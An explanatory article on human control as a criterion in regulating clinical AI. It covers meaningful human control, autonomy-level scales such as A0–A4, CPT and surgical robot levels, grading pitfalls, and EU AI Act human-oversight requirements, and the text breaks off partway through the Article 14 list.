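# Human control as a criterion in the regulatory assessment of clinical AI

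## What human control means and what is being assessed

Clinical AI is software that uses machine learning to inform, recommend, make or carry out decisions in patient care. It includes programs that mark suspicious areas on scans, scores that estimate a patient's risk of sepsis, and language models that draft notes and replies to patients. Regulators, hospitals and lawmakers often require that a clinician stay in control of such software. *Clinician in the loop* (Toro-Tobon and colleagues, 2026) reports that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), the European Union and the World Health Organization all recommend that clinicians review and approve AI outputs before anyone acts on them. An assessor who uses human control as a criterion can examine how much control a product leaves to the clinician, whether clinicians manage to use it, and whether the benefits of requiring it outweigh the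 drawbacks.

Toro-Tobon and colleagues describe a routine case in which an endocrinologist examines a patient's thyroid by ultrasound and judges a nodule to be a benign cyst. An AI tool flags it as highly suspicious for cancer. If the endocrinologist accepts the output, the patient may undergo unnecessary and potentially harmful care. Overriding it requires the endocrinologist to document the decision, reassure the patient and justify not doing a biopsy. If the tool turns out to be right, the override will have delayed the patient's cancer treatment, and the endocrinologist may be liable.

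When a physician has reviewed an AI tool's output, the clinic has complied with any rule that requires review. Whether the review protected the patient depends on other factors, such as whether the physician knew how often the tool mistakes cysts for tumours, had time to look at the images again, and could overrule the tool without repercussions. An assessor has to work out which of these would make the approval more than a formality.

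### Loops, oversight and automation bias

"Human in the loop" means that a person must approve each output before it takes effect. The endocrinologist is in the loop because no biopsy happens without a physician's order. With a "human on the loop", the system acts by itself while a person watches and can step in. Poursoltan, Boussina and colleagues (2026), in *Generating Real‐World Evidence From AI Deployed in Health Systems*, give hospital examples of both. A clinician who receives an alert that a patient may be deteriorating, and then decides whether to order tests, is in the loop. Staff are on the loop when a model starts contacting patients or sorting them by urgency and the staff check flagged or sampled cases afterwards. Such a check helps the patient only if someone finds the error in time to correct it.

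Poursoltan and colleagues add two further arrangements. In silent deployment, the software runs in the background and nobody treating patients sees its outputs. In automated use, it completes a task and hands over only the cases that meet set criteria. They think a human in the loop may remain the right arrangement for many uses in the long term, and they do not regard automation as the natural end point. Finer scales that grade a system's level of autonomy build on the same distinctions.

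The American Medical Informatics Association (AMIA) considers "human in the loop" a "widely endorsed but poorly defined" concept. AMIA's 2026 *Proposed Policy Positions* divide it into four loops. In the design loop, clinicians and patients help to shape the tool. In the clinical loop, someone at the point of care accepts, changes or overrides an output. The governance loop covers who approves a tool for use and on what evidence, and the learning loop covers who monitors and updates it afterwards. The endocrinologist takes part only in the clinical loop. If the vendor changes the software next month and it begins to flag more cysts, someone in the learning loop has to notice.

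Article 14 of the EU AI Act uses the term "human oversight" for people's ability to understand, monitor, override and stop an AI system. One of the main threats to it is automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output even when other available information shows that it is wrong. The 2026 review *Augmentation or erosion?* recounts how researchers first described this bias in aviation and later documented it in clinical decision support. For example, an endocrinologist might see a plain cyst on the screen but order a biopsy because the tool recommended it. If the tool had instead called the nodule benign and the endocrinologist had stopped looking because they welcomed that answer, the fault would be confirmation bias.

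Counting approvals does not reveal either bias. Poursoltan and colleagues point out that when clinicians make few edits to AI drafts, the drafts may be accurate or the clinicians may be reviewing them too lightly. Disagreement is just as hard to interpret. They cite a study in which generative models extracted quality measures from hospital records, and the AI was right in nearly half of the cases where it and the human abstractors disagreed. Someone has to establish the correct answer independently before such figures can show anything about control.

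### Meaningful human control

The phrase "meaningful human control" comes from the debate on lethal autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without human intervention once launched. A common safeguard was to require an operator somewhere "in the kill chain". Critics found this too loose because operators often had little information or time, and the way the machine presented its findings could bias them, as *Human–machine coordination in mixed traffic as a problem of Meaningful Human Control* recounts. The advocacy group Article 36 formulated a stricter principle, that humans and not algorithms must remain in control of decisions about lethal force, and so morally responsible for them. Many states and scholars adopted the principle, but it lacked a detailed theory of what such control consists of. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018) set out to supply one in *Meaningful Human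 Control over Autonomous Systems*.

Having a human present does not ensure human control. A person may be able to influence some parts of a process but not the parts that matter morally, or may know so little that the job amounts to pressing a button when a light goes on. Someone whose choices do bring about the outcome may still be unable to respond properly under the circumstances, or may misjudge what the machine can do. Criminal responsibility also usually requires knowledge, intention, capacity and opportunity. If lawmakers hold a person responsible who lacks these, the attribution is unfair and courts will find it hard to enforce. A physician who signs off AI readings can be in the same position.

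Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven base their theory on the work of the philosophers John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza, who hold that people are responsible for an action when they have "guidance control" over it. This requires that the mechanism leading to the action respond to reasons and be the person's own. An agoraphobic who sees good reason to go out and help someone in the street, but cannot, fails the first requirement, and a victim of brainwashing fails the second. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven treat the machine as part of the mechanism through which people act, and derive two necessary conditions for human control, tracking and tracing.

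**Tracking** requires a decision-making system to respond to the human moral reasons that are relevant in the circumstances, however many devices and layers of software lie between the person and the effect. To make this precise they borrow from Robert Nozick's theory of knowledge. Let P be a state of affairs, such as "this nodule is malignant", and let M be the method for finding out whether P holds. M tracks P if:

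- were P false, M would not report P;
- were P true, M would report P.

Both statements cover situations that have not occurred, which is how tracking differs from a good test score. Their example is a classifier that distinguished photographs of wolves and huskies without error, but did so by detecting snow in the background. It would have classified a husky in the snow as a wolf. A thyroid tool that had learned to recognise the scanner used at a specialist cancer clinic would fail in the same way. Probabilistic systems can still meet the tracking condition, but somebody has to decide how much reliability is enough for the purpose.

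The system must respond to people's reasons as well as to the facts. Suppose the thyroid patient is frail and would refuse surgery whatever a biopsy showed. The case for a biopsy then weakens, and the treatment should change accordingly. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven count the human operators and the interface as parts of the system, so the endocrinologist can respond to these reasons if the software does not, provided that the tool and the clinic's procedures allow it.

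**Tracing** requires that at least one person who designs or uses the system understands what it can do and what effects it may have, and also understands that others may rightly hold them to account for those effects. The name comes from tracing responsibility back in time. A drunk driver may be incapable of driving safely at the moment of the crash, but is responsible for having chosen to drink before driving. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven imagine a case in which nobody meets the condition, because the programmers know an autonomous weapon's limits but consider its use the commanders' business, and the commanders accept responsibility but overrate the weapon because they lack training. The clinical equivalent would be a developer who knows that the tool overcalls cysts and an endocrinologist who knows that signing makes them accountable, with no one who knows both.

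This account departs from the usual demand for a human in the loop. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven argue that a person can control an outcome from a distance in time and space if the tracking and tracing conditions hold. They therefore reject the claim, made by some critics of autonomous weapons, that an operator must decide on each attack shortly before it happens. However, they doubt that commanders' present training and procedures are good enough for control at a distance. Their remedies include better machines, training, licensing and changes to the surroundings, such as separate lanes for self-driving cars that cannot deal safely with cyclists. On their view, having a person approve every output is not enough for meaningful control and may not always be necessary.

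Human control does not guarantee a good result. A commander who knowingly uses an indiscriminate weapon in an unlawful attack controls it, and is culpable for that reason. Clinicians could likewise have full control of a medical product that does not benefit patients, so an assessor has to establish the clinical benefit separately.

The theory has gaps that matter in medicine. Kozlovski (2025), in *Reasons underdetermination in meaningful human control*, objects that its defenders have said little about cases in which the relevant reasons, once weighed, favour no single action. For a small nodule of uncertain character, a biopsy now and a second scan in some months may both be defensible. An assessor then has no single right answer to check the system's response against. Kozlovski also notes that the theory deliberately leaves open whether tracing requires expert knowledge of a system's inner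 logic or only knowledge of how it usually behaves. Only the weaker requirement looks practicable for clinicians, since even the developers of deep neural networks struggle to explain individual outputs.

### The concept in health care

Writers on health AI have adopted the phrase "meaningful human control" more readily than the theory behind it. *Meaningful Human Control over AI for Health?* (Hille, Hummel and Braun, 2023) is a systematic review of publications up to September 2021. The reviewers searched five databases for texts that combined the phrase with a health topic, and added an existing collection of AI ethics guidelines. Of the resulting 42 records, the earliest from 2016, 28 contained only one or two paragraphs on the concept, and 8 mentioned tracking and tracing. The reviewers coded 168 passages and found that 124 did not mention what the control was for. The most common purposes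 named were compliance with ethical or legal norms (23 passages) and the attribution of responsibility (22). Hille and colleagues conclude that no robust concept of meaningful human control exists for health.

The review's database search used the exact phrase, so it missed work on the same problem under other names, such as automation bias. The search also ended five years ago. The review is good evidence that the term had little content in health care at the time, but weaker evidence that researchers had no useful ideas about control.

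Hille and colleagues propose dividing human control into three activities: enabling, exercising and evaluating it. Enabling control means putting the necessary conditions in place, which in the coded passages is mainly the task of designers (19 mentions). Exercising it means steering or monitoring the system in use, which falls mostly to clinicians (25 mentions) and occasionally to patients (5). Evaluating it means checking whether control exists or existed, and the only evaluator the reviewers report is executive authority (2 mentions). In the thyroid case, a vendor that discloses the tool's error rate on cysts enables control, the endocrinologist exercises it, and a colleague who later compares a sample of overrides with the patients' eventual diagnoses evaluates it. The three activities influence one another and need not happen in sequence. Regulators and other assessors work mainly on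 evaluation, which the reviewed literature covers least.

Fanny Ficuciello and colleagues discuss surgical robots in one of the fuller treatments in the review. They use "meaningful" to rule out a "perfunctory validation of robotic actions" by someone without the time or the grounds for an informed judgement. They also accept that surgeons may have to give up control in emergencies where a robot acting alone would serve the patient better.

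More recent work comes closer to something an assessor could test. In a 2026 commentary, Davy van de Sande, Nicoleta Economou-Zavlanos and Michel van Genderen name four conditions for effective oversight. Duke Health's *Meaningful oversight of medical AI beyond human in the loop* summarises these as knowledge of the system, time to assess its outputs, authority to challenge them and the practical ability to intervene. In *Oversight asymmetry in AI-assisted clinical documentation*, Atiku, Olakotan and colleagues (2026) add that whether these capacities are enough depends on the checking a particular task demands. Five minutes may be plenty for one kind of output but far too little for another, and a clearer explanation from the software does not make up for missing time. Their evidence is thin, consisting of 64 Reddit discussions and no observed use of AI, and they offer the idea as a proposition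 for others to test. Combining these conditions with tracing gives a working definition, in which human control is meaningful when people have the knowledge, time and power to steer a system's decisions and can fairly answer for them.

Authors disagree on how much checking this involves. Verdicchio and Perin (2022), in *When Doctors and AI Interact*, consider a doctor who misses a cancer because an imaging system failed to indicate it. They define meaningful human control as a set of due diligence duties for designers, manufacturers, distributors and users. Under what they call the principle of confidence, the doctor may normally rely on the system, much as members of a surgical team rely on each other. The doctor must contradict it if there are concrete signs of error, for instance when someone uses the system outside its authorised scope. On this view, a physician can properly approve a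 reading without repeating the whole analysis. Verdicchio and Perin acknowledge two difficulties. A doctor has to examine the output to notice signs of error, and the principle assumes that the system is normally reliable, which is not yet known for some products.

If clinicians are to take a system partly on trust, somebody else must have checked it. Hille and colleagues include validation and certification among the ways designers can enable control, an idea two of the three had proposed with other colleagues in 2020. Validation means showing with evidence that a product, or a clinician working with it, does what its maker or user claims in the intended setting. Certification is a formal statement by a responsible body that a product, firm, hospital or person meets a set standard. The 2020 proposal would apply validation and certification to both algorithms and their developers. Clinicians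 and hospitals would look for them as signs of careful development before using a tool. Regulators could also make approval depend on evidence that the tool reliably improves patients' outcomes, a sound risk assessment and training that limits bias.

The same proposal extends to legal regimes, which would be judged by whether they promote meaningful human control. The options under discussion included strict liability, compulsory insurance, a form of legal personhood for AI systems, and a mandatory human in the loop who would answer for the decision. A mandatory human in the loop does not pass this test automatically, because a law can make clinicians answer for outputs that they have no means of examining. The proposal is normative and includes no data on whether certified tools leave clinicians with more control, and a certificate can become a mere label. The test is also incomplete for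 laws, because a regime might strengthen control but delay treatment so much that patients are worse off.

### Product, deployment and rule

An assessor can apply the criterion of human control to a product before sale, to its use in a particular hospital, or to a proposed rule. *Clinicians in the Loop of Medical AI* (Price, 2026) describes a similar division in governance. Bodies such as the FDA or national accreditation laboratories can do some of the work centrally, and hospitals must do some locally. Much of the rest falls to the clinician in the room, who, according to a growing body of research, is poorly prepared for it.

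The medical device regulator assesses the product. It decides whether a manufacturer may sell a device for its intended purpose, which is the use the manufacturer declares. It bases the decision on evidence of safety and performance, most of which the manufacturer supplies, and it can demand corrections or a withdrawal if problems emerge after that. The FDA reviews devices itself. In the European Union, manufacturers of all but the lowest-risk devices generally need a conformity assessment by a notified body, an organisation that a member state has designated for the task. Some clinical AI never goes through either process. Toro-Tobon and colleagues note that risk scores that hospitals develop for their own emergency departments, and general-purpose generative tools in primary care, are often unregulated. For the thyroid tool, a product assessment would examine whether a suitably trained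 endocrinologist who follows the instructions can recognise a false flag and override it.

Assessing a deployment requires examining the staff, the workload and the local procedures. Omeljančiuk, Peičius and colleagues (2026) explain in *Beyond Algorithmic Oversight* that the EU AI Act requires the institution to assign oversight to a person with the necessary competence, training and authority. They warn that software may permit overrides even where clinical conditions discourage them, because each override takes time and requires further tests. Workloads also differ greatly between settings. The *Lancet* article *Who's really in the loop?* describes low-income and middle-income countries where clinicians look after very large numbers of patients with few diagnostic resources. A hospital therefore has to decide who reviews the outputs, when, with what information and with what power to reverse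 a decision, as *Institutional Approval Is Not Public Authorization* recommends. Even with good arrangements, only the clinician and the patient can judge whether a system is suitable for that patient, which Omeljančiuk and colleagues distinguish from whether the system is safe.

A rule requires yet another kind of assessment. Suppose a legislature considers requiring a physician's signature on every AI-assisted thyroid reading nationwide. The usual tool is a regulatory impact assessment, a structured comparison of the expected costs and benefits of a proposed rule and its alternatives. The benefits would be the errors physicians catch because of the requirement. The costs would include physicians' time, any delay in treatment, and the correct readings they wrongly change. The alternatives include stricter testing before sale, audits of a sample of readings, and no new rule.

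Evidence gathered for one of these assessments does not carry over to the others. A trial in which attentive endocrinologists catch most of the thyroid tool's false alarms supports approving the tool. It does not establish that a hospital's own staff will do as well at the end of a crowded clinic, or that a law requiring a signature on every reading would prevent enough harm to justify the hours it takes.

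## Grading how much control a system leaves to clinicians

An assessor usually starts by establishing what the software does on its own. A level of autonomy is a grade for how much a system does without a person approving the particular case. Several scales exist, and the same product can score high on one and low on another because the scales measure different things.

Vendors' vocabulary is a poor guide to the grade. Many products are now labelled "agentic", which suggests software that pursues a goal through several steps. *The Doctor Will (Still) See You Now* (2026), a qualitative study of health-care AI, describes how disagreement over the word makes it hard to assign accountability. *Agentic AI and related systems in nursing and nursing-adjacent work*, a review, had to set its own three criteria: the software takes more than one action towards a goal, changes its next step in response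 to new information, and either uses outside tools, changes its surroundings or hands over to someone else. The review warns that these criteria are not a validated measure of autonomy. Software could meet all three and still need a nurse's approval before anything reaches the patient.

### The A0 to A4 scale

Liu and Liu (2026) propose five levels in *From Decision Support to Delegated Clinical Action*, a viewpoint published that November in the *Journal of Medical Internet Research*. The examples below illustrate the levels for a patient with high blood pressure.

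- A0, informational support: the system presents information, such as a summary of past treatment.
- A1, advisory decision support: the system recommends something, such as a change of drug.
- A2, human-confirmed execution: the system prepares an action that is ready to carry out, such as a complete order, and a person must authorise it.
- A3, bounded delegated action: the system carries out certain actions within set limits, such as renewing a listed drug, and nobody approves the individual case.
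- A4, adaptive autonomous management: the system manages treatment over time and adapts what it does, for instance by adjusting doses for months as new readings come in.

The level applies to a task paired with an action, within the workflow where the software runs. For example, the task could be to work out whether a prescription is due for renewal, and the action to send the renewal to the pharmacy. If one clinic lets the software send renewals and another has a physician sign each one, the same function is A3 in the first clinic and A2 in the second. A regulator that assesses the product before sale can therefore grade only the workflow that the manufacturer describes, and each hospital has to check whether the grade applies to its own workflow.

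Liu and Liu set the level by who has the authority to execute the action and whether a person authorises each case. They describe the arrangement further by how much the output influences the decision, how far its effects extend in time, and whether the system can adapt its scope. A summary that leaves out a past allergic reaction may influence a prescription more than an explicit recommendation does, but the summary is still A0. A low level therefore does not mean that the software has little effect on care.

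Two boundaries matter most. Liu and Liu call the one between A1 and A2 the action-enablement boundary. Below it, a physician who agrees with the advice still has to choose the dose and write the order. Above it, the order already exists and needs only approval, which saves work but also removes a chance for the physician to notice a mistake. Liu and Liu therefore require the authorisation at A2 to be explicit, informed and specific to the case.

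The delegation boundary lies between A2 and A3. From A3 onward, the system may act without anyone authorising that case at the time. A physician who approved a renewal protocol in January has not authorised a particular patient's renewal in June. *Artificial Intelligence in Healthcare* draws the same line between drafting a set of orders for a clinician's approval and placing an order autonomously.

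Some systems announce an action and go ahead unless someone objects. An older ten-level scale by the engineer Thomas Sheridan, which *Exploring trends and autonomy levels of adaptive business intelligence in healthcare* summarises, distinguishes this from requiring approval. At level 5 the system acts only if the user approves, and at level 6 the user has a set time to veto the action. By Liu and Liu's criterion, the veto arrangement counts as delegation, because the action takes effect without anyone's authorisation if the physician doesn't see the message in time.

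Liu and Liu think A1 or A2 may remain appropriate, and do not treat A4 as the goal. They would use a "scope of practice" to record what a system is permitted to do and a safety case to support each permission. Both instruments belong to certification.

### Grading one product function by function

Many products span several levels. The procedure in *Enhancing Physician Resilience to Generative AI* begins by dividing the workflow into tasks, such as summarising a record or reviewing medication. For each task, an assessor can ask what the software produces, whether that output could take effect as it stands, who must act before it does, and what happens if nobody responds.

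Suppose a clinic buys a single product to help manage high blood pressure. It does four things.

The system summarises the patient's record before a visit. Nothing happens unless the physician reads the summary and acts on it, so this function is A0. If the summary ended with "consider stopping the diuretic", the assessor would grade that sentence separately as A1 because it is advice.

The product also calculates the patient's stroke risk and suggests a drug. The physician may ignore the suggestion and has to write an order to follow it, so this function is graded A1.

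When the physician opens the ordering screen, the product fills in the drug, dose and duration. The order is executable, but the pharmacy receives it only after the physician approves it. This is A2 if the physician sees the patient's details and approves this specific order.

Finally, the product renews existing prescriptions. The clinic has approved a written protocol that allows renewal if the drug is on a list, the dose has not changed and a recent blood test was normal. The software checks these conditions and sends the renewal to the pharmacy, and a physician reads the list of renewals at the end of the week. This function is graded A3. The physician may notice a faulty protocol during the weekly reading, but by then patients may have been taking the wrong tablets for days.

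The product has no single level. Grading it "A1, decision support" would leave out the renewals, and grading it "A3" would imply that the software prescribes new drugs by itself.

The level can also differ between patients within one function. In *The case for delegated AI autonomy for Human AI teaming in healthcare*, Jia et al. (2025) propose that a system should act autonomously for some cases and only support the clinician in others, according to defined criteria. They expect this to reduce review time while allowing for the tool's limitations. An assessor would have to grade both groups of cases and examine the criteria that separate them. If the software wrongly classes a patient with failing kidneys as routine, that patient's renewal goes out at A3 when it should have waited for a physician at A2.

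### Who acts, who decides and what shapes the decision

The American Medical Association (AMA) has its own scale for Current Procedural Terminology (CPT), the code set US clinicians use to bill for services. *CPT Appendix S*, which the CPT panel revised in May 2026, divides software into three categories by its output and the role of that output in care. Assistive software provides clinically relevant data without calculating a score or drawing a conclusion. Augmentative software derives something new from the data, such as a risk score, and its contribution to managing patients must be documented. Autonomous software produces a clinically meaningful interpretation without a physician taking part.

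"Autonomous" here describes how the software gets from input to output. It does not imply that the software acts on the result. The category has three levels:

- At Level I, a physician or other qualified professional must decide whether to implement the recommendation.
- At Level II, the clinician has a reasonable opportunity to cancel the action before it happens, for example after an alert.
- At Level III, the software starts managing the patient and continues unless a clinician intervenes.

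An earlier wording, in the AMA's *Appendix S Artificial Intelligence Taxonomy for Medical Services and Procedures*, is clearer. The physician had to act for a Level I recommendation to be carried out, whereas at Level III the software had already begun and the physician had to take the initiative to contest it.

*Developing current procedural terminology codes that describe the work performed by machines* explains that the AMA's working group wanted the categories to describe the machine's work relative to the physician's. They suit that purpose, but they can mislead an assessor of human control. The drug suggestion in the example appears to be "autonomous, Level I", because the software derives a risk and recommends a specific treatment based on it, yet it is only A1 on Liu and Liu's scale.

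A draft law from Utah, the state that let an AI system renew prescriptions, classifies systems in another way. According to Nonalgorithmic's *Utah tested autonomous AI. Now it writes down the rules of engagement* (2026), an assistive system takes no clinical action without a licensed provider's "affirmative decision". A directive system may act first under an approved written protocol, and a provider reviews the action afterwards. An integrated autonomous system diagnoses, treats or prescribes drugs without "meaningful review". The table applies the three schemes to the blood pressure product.

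| Function | What must happen before it affects the patient | A0–A4 level | CPT category | Class in Utah's draft |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summarises the record | Physician reads it and decides what to do | A0 | Assistive | Assistive |
| Suggests a drug | Physician decides and writes an order | A1 | Autonomous, Level I | Assistive |
| Drafts the order | Physician approves the order | A2 | Autonomous, Level I | Assistive |
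| Renews a prescription | Software confirms that the protocol's conditions hold | A3 | Autonomous, Level III | Directive |

The CPT categories separate summaries from suggestions but group suggestions with drafted orders. They are more precise than the A0 to A4 scale about delegated action because they distinguish a chance to cancel beforehand from a need to intervene afterwards. Utah's draft puts everything that waits for a provider's decision in one class. Neither the CPT categories nor the Utah classes would give an assessor much help in judging how easily a physician could approve a wrong order.

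The International Electrotechnical Commission's technical report IEC TR 60601-4-1 covers medical equipment in general and is described as a guide for manufacturers to risk management and usability engineering for devices with a "degree of autonomy" (IEC, 2017). The report uses four functions: monitor, generate, select and execute. In the blood pressure example, these would correspond to following the patient's readings, producing the treatment options, choosing one and sending the order. The assessor can ask whether the person or the machine performs each function. The report works through examples such as a leg exoskeleton and a machine for reshaping bone, and its annex gives three sample methods for classifying the degree of autonomy, which it calls descriptive, binary and weighted. A grade under this report therefore means little unless the manufacturer also states which method it used.

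Lee, Baker and colleagues (2024) object in *Levels of autonomy in FDA-cleared surgical robots* that the IEC taxonomy concentrates on technical metrics and neglects how people and robots interact. The objection is only partly fair, since usability engineering is one of the IEC report's stated purposes. But listing who performs each function does not show whether the person assigned to "select" understands the options.

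### Levels for surgical robots

Surgical robots have the most developed scales because the division of labour between surgeon and robot is physical. *Autonomy in surgical robots and its meaningful human control* (Ficuciello, Tamburrini and colleagues, 2019) starts from a six-level hierarchy that Yang and colleagues published in 2017. At level 0 the robot only reproduces the surgeon's movements, perhaps with tremor removed. At level 1 it constrains or corrects them. At level 2 it carries out a task the surgeon has selected, and at level 3 it also generates strategies from which the surgeon chooses. At level 4 it performs an entire procedure under supervision, and at level 5 it works without supervision. Ficuciello and colleagues left levels 4 and 5 aside because they considered them technologically remote.

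They add an account of what the surgeon must be able to do at each level. A level 1 robot may resist a movement the surgeon intends because its software has marked that region as forbidden. The surgeon then needs a way to override the correction, and enough time and information to judge whether to use it. If the robot itself has learned where the forbidden regions are, the surgeon has to check its behaviour more often than if a human had drawn them. At level 2 the surgeon must watch without holding the instruments and be able to step in promptly. At level 3 the surgeon must understand why the robot proposes a strategy and how it compares with the alternatives.

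Two robots at the same level can require very different supervision. ROBODOC mills bone for hip replacements, and STAR has stitched together the intestine of an anaesthetised pig. Ficuciello and colleagues place both tasks at level 2. Bone is rigid and the robot can measure it precisely beforehand, whereas soft tissue shifts with breathing and blood flow. Someone supervising STAR therefore has to be more vigilant and must also judge how well the robot adapts to changes it did not predict. In microsurgery, the need for supervision could defeat one purpose of automation, which is to let less experienced surgeons join tiny vessels. Perhaps only a highly experienced microsurgeon could tell when the robot was going wrong.

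Lee and colleagues used a related scale to classify the surgical robots that the FDA had cleared. They searched databases in March and December 2023, screened 37,981 records and identified 49 robots. Of these, 42 were at level 1, 4 at level 2 and 3 at level 3, with none higher. The level 3 robots plan bone milling, prostate biopsies or hair follicle extraction, then carry out the procedure once a surgeon has approved the plan.

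Under that last condition, a level 3 surgical robot would often be A2 on Liu and Liu's scale, because a surgeon who approves a plan for this patient has authorised the particular case. The numbers transfer poorly between scales because the surgical levels rise with what the robot can plan and do, while the A0 to A4 levels rise when a person's authorisation is no longer required.

### How grading goes wrong

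The easiest mistake is to give one label to a product with many functions. Lee and colleagues labelled each robot by its highest capability. This is reasonable for tracking how far the technology has come, but a hospital learns little from it about the robot's other functions. Ficuciello and colleagues in effect grade STAR twice, at level 2 for stitching and level 3 for planning the stitches.

Shujaat (2026), in *A six-level clinical autonomy framework for artificial intelligence in dentistry*, recommends grading each function separately and gives the example of a system for dental implants. One module marks anatomical structures on a scan and a clinician confirms them, which is level 2 (advisory). Another guides a robotic drill along a path the clinician has approved, which is level 3 (conditional autonomy). Evidence for the first module should show analytical accuracy, while evidence for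 the second should show that the drilling is safe and can be reliably interrupted. When one function seems to span several levels, Shujaat assigns the highest level of delegated execution that the validated conditions of use permit. This rule is cautious, but it works only if the assessor has first separated the functions properly.

*Toward Autonomous Clinics* recommends reporting four dimensions instead of one label: what the robot can do, from sensing to execution; what advice the AI can give; how many steps the workflow can complete without a person's input; and who sets the goals, approves risky actions and is accountable for the result. This profile is harder to put on a certificate than a single label, but it would distinguish a capable robot under close supervision from a simple, unsupervised one.

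A declared level may also differ from actual use. A 2022 presentation by the International Medical Device Regulators Forum (IMDRF, 2022) sorted 49 AI devices by whether users could verify the AI and whether they could rely or act on it. Of these, 12 provide information, 23 assist human decisions and 14 decide in place of an expert. For the assisting group, the presentation quotes an instruction that clinicians must not use the output "as the primary interpretation". If busy cardiologists read the software's report first and look at the heart tracing only when something seems odd, the device has moved towards deciding in their place, even though its software and label have not changed.

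The same drift can occur with the drafted orders. If the clinic adds a button that lets a physician approve sixty orders at once, the function is still A2 on paper, but the approvals are no longer informed or specific to each case. By Liu and Liu's definition, the clinic has then delegated the decision in practice. These approvals would also fall short of the "meaningful review" in Utah's draft, which requires a provider to evaluate "the specific output for the specific individual" before it reaches the patient. To grade the function correctly, an assessor has to look at the approval logs and watch people work, as well as read the manual.

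Official terminology can similarly lag behind products. Since 2015 the FDA has preferred the term "robotically-assisted surgical devices", reasoning that the surgeon directly and continuously controls every cleared system. But Lee and colleagues found seven cleared systems that can carry out automated actions without the surgeon's continuous control.

A more serious problem is that a scale may record whether a person is present but not whether they can refuse. The thyroid tool that flags suspicious nodules is A1 whether a clinic welcomes disagreement or reprimands clinicians for every override. The CPT definition of Level II partly addresses this by requiring a "reasonable opportunity" to cancel, but it does not specify how long that is.

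When a system acts physically, clinicians can have almost no time to intervene. A second viewpoint, Liu and Liu's *Governing Embodied AI in Clinical Care* (2026), argues for assigning human control where intervention can affect the outcome. It proposes limiting a robot's authority by how recoverable its failures are. This depends on whether someone can detect a failure, interrupt it, and reverse it or compensate for it clinically, and on whether the possible harm has a limit. For example, a nurse with a stop button counts as the supervisor of a robot that turns patients in bed on any of the scales. But if a patient can slide off the mattress faster than the nurse can press the button, the robot needs a physical barrier or a narrower task.

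An assessor can deal with this by recording the conditions of refusal next to the level. *The robotic PIANO*, a review of robotic surgery, recommends declaring each automated function's override rights, handover plan, failure modes and accountable supervisor, among other things. For the prescription renewals, the record might state that any physician can cancel a renewal until the pharmacy dispenses it, that the screen shows the latest blood test, and that silence counts as consent. A reader could see from the last entry that physicians may not use their right to cancel.

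### Whether assessors agree

A scale is of limited use to a regulator if two competent assessors give the same function different levels. No published study appears to have tested whether assessors agree when using any of the scales discussed here. Liu and Liu apply theirs to documented systems and hypothetical scenarios to illustrate the reasoning, and call for independent evaluation of agreement between assessors. Shujaat provides a checklist to make grading more consistent but leaves measuring agreement to future work. In Lee and colleagues' review, one researcher screened the records and identified the robots, and the article reports no measure of agreement on the robots' levels.

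There is some reason to expect disagreement. Ficuciello and colleagues place robots that only reproduce the surgeon's movements, such as the da Vinci system in its standard use, at level 0. Lee and colleagues reserve level 0 for equipment without a robot and count remote operation and tremor filtering as level 1. The da Vinci, the best-known surgical robot, therefore gets a different level on each scale, although both scales draw on the 2017 hierarchy. This difference comes from the definitions and does not show how well people would agree when using the same one.

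A proper test would give several assessors the same descriptions of workflows and have them grade each function independently. The percentage of matching grades would not be enough, because most products may fall into one level. If two people assigned levels at random in the proportions that Lee and colleagues found, they would still agree about 75% of the time. Cohen's kappa, a standard statistic, corrects for this:

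κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

With chance agreement at 75%, a 90% match gives a kappa of only about 0.6, where 1 would be perfect agreement and 0 no better than chance. The test results should also show agreement at the delegation boundary separately, because confusing A2 with A3 means that the assessors disagree about whether anyone approves the patient's treatment, while confusing A0 with A1 changes the description of a product. The most informative cases would be hard ones, such as veto periods, bulk approvals and systems that act alone for only some patients.

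## Which legal requirements for human control apply

Once an assessor knows what each function does without approval, they identify the laws that apply to it. In the United States, a clinician's review can take software out of medical device regulation. In the European Union, it usually doesn't change a product's classification, but manufacturers must design high-risk products so that people can oversee them. Other laws give patients rights against decisions made without human involvement, or reserve certain decisions for clinicians.

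### Classification under the EU AI Act

The AI Act distinguishes the provider, who develops a system and puts it on the market, from the deployer, who uses it professionally. For clinical AI, the provider is usually the device manufacturer and the deployer a hospital or practice. Most of their duties apply only if the system is "high-risk". Under Article 6(1), a system is high-risk if it is a medical device, or a safety component of one, and the device needs a conformity assessment by a notified body. Software that recommends a diagnosis or treatment generally needs such an assessment.

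Placing a physician between the software and the patient does not change whether the software is high-risk. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (May 2026) discuss human involvement in connection with Annex III, the Act's list of sensitive uses. A summary by the law firm Addleshaw Goddard, *EU AI Act draft Commission guidelines classification high risk AI systems*, explains that a person's involvement does not affect classification because it cannot change the purpose or area for which the provider intends a system. According to Mondaq's *EU AI Act Commission draft guidelines on classification of high-risk AI systems*, human oversight is instead a prerequisite for complying with Article 14.

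Article 6(3) provides an exception to Annex III that depends partly on what people do. It exempts listed systems that pose no significant risk, for example because they only do preparatory work for a person's assessment. Bauer (2026) reports in *Doctrine as a Fixed Point* that, under the draft guidelines, a provider cannot qualify for this exception by adding a person who cannot overturn the output. For example, Annex III lists software that ranks emergency patients by urgency. If a nurse has to confirm each ranking but cannot change it, the confirmation does not help the software qualify for the exception.

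The exception does not apply to medical devices that are high-risk under Article 6(1). These devices remain high-risk even if a reviewer has full power to overrule the software. The guidelines are a draft, and the final version will not bind the courts, but on this point they follow the structure of the Act.

### Article 14: what the manufacturer must make possible

Article 14 requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can effectively oversee them while they are in use. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (Langer, Lazar and Baum, 2025) reprints the full text, which gives the aim as preventing or minimising risks to health, safety or fundamental rights. These include risks from reasonably foreseeable misuse as well as from intended use. A manufacturer that can foresee physicians approving drafted orders in bulk therefore has reason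 to design against it.

The oversight measures must be commensurate with the system's risks, its level of autonomy and the context of use. The Act provides no scale for autonomy, so an assessor could use one of the scales for clinical AI. The provider can build measures into the product where technically feasible, or identify measures for the hospital or clinic to carry out. For the prescription renewals described earlier, the product might block any renewal after an abnormal blood test, or the clinic might check renewals daily instead of weekly.

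The provider must supply the system in such a way that the people who oversee it are able, "as appropriate and proportionate", to:

- understand its relevant capacities and limitations, and monitor it for anomalies and unexpected performance;
- remain aware of the risk of automation bias;
- interpret the output correctly;
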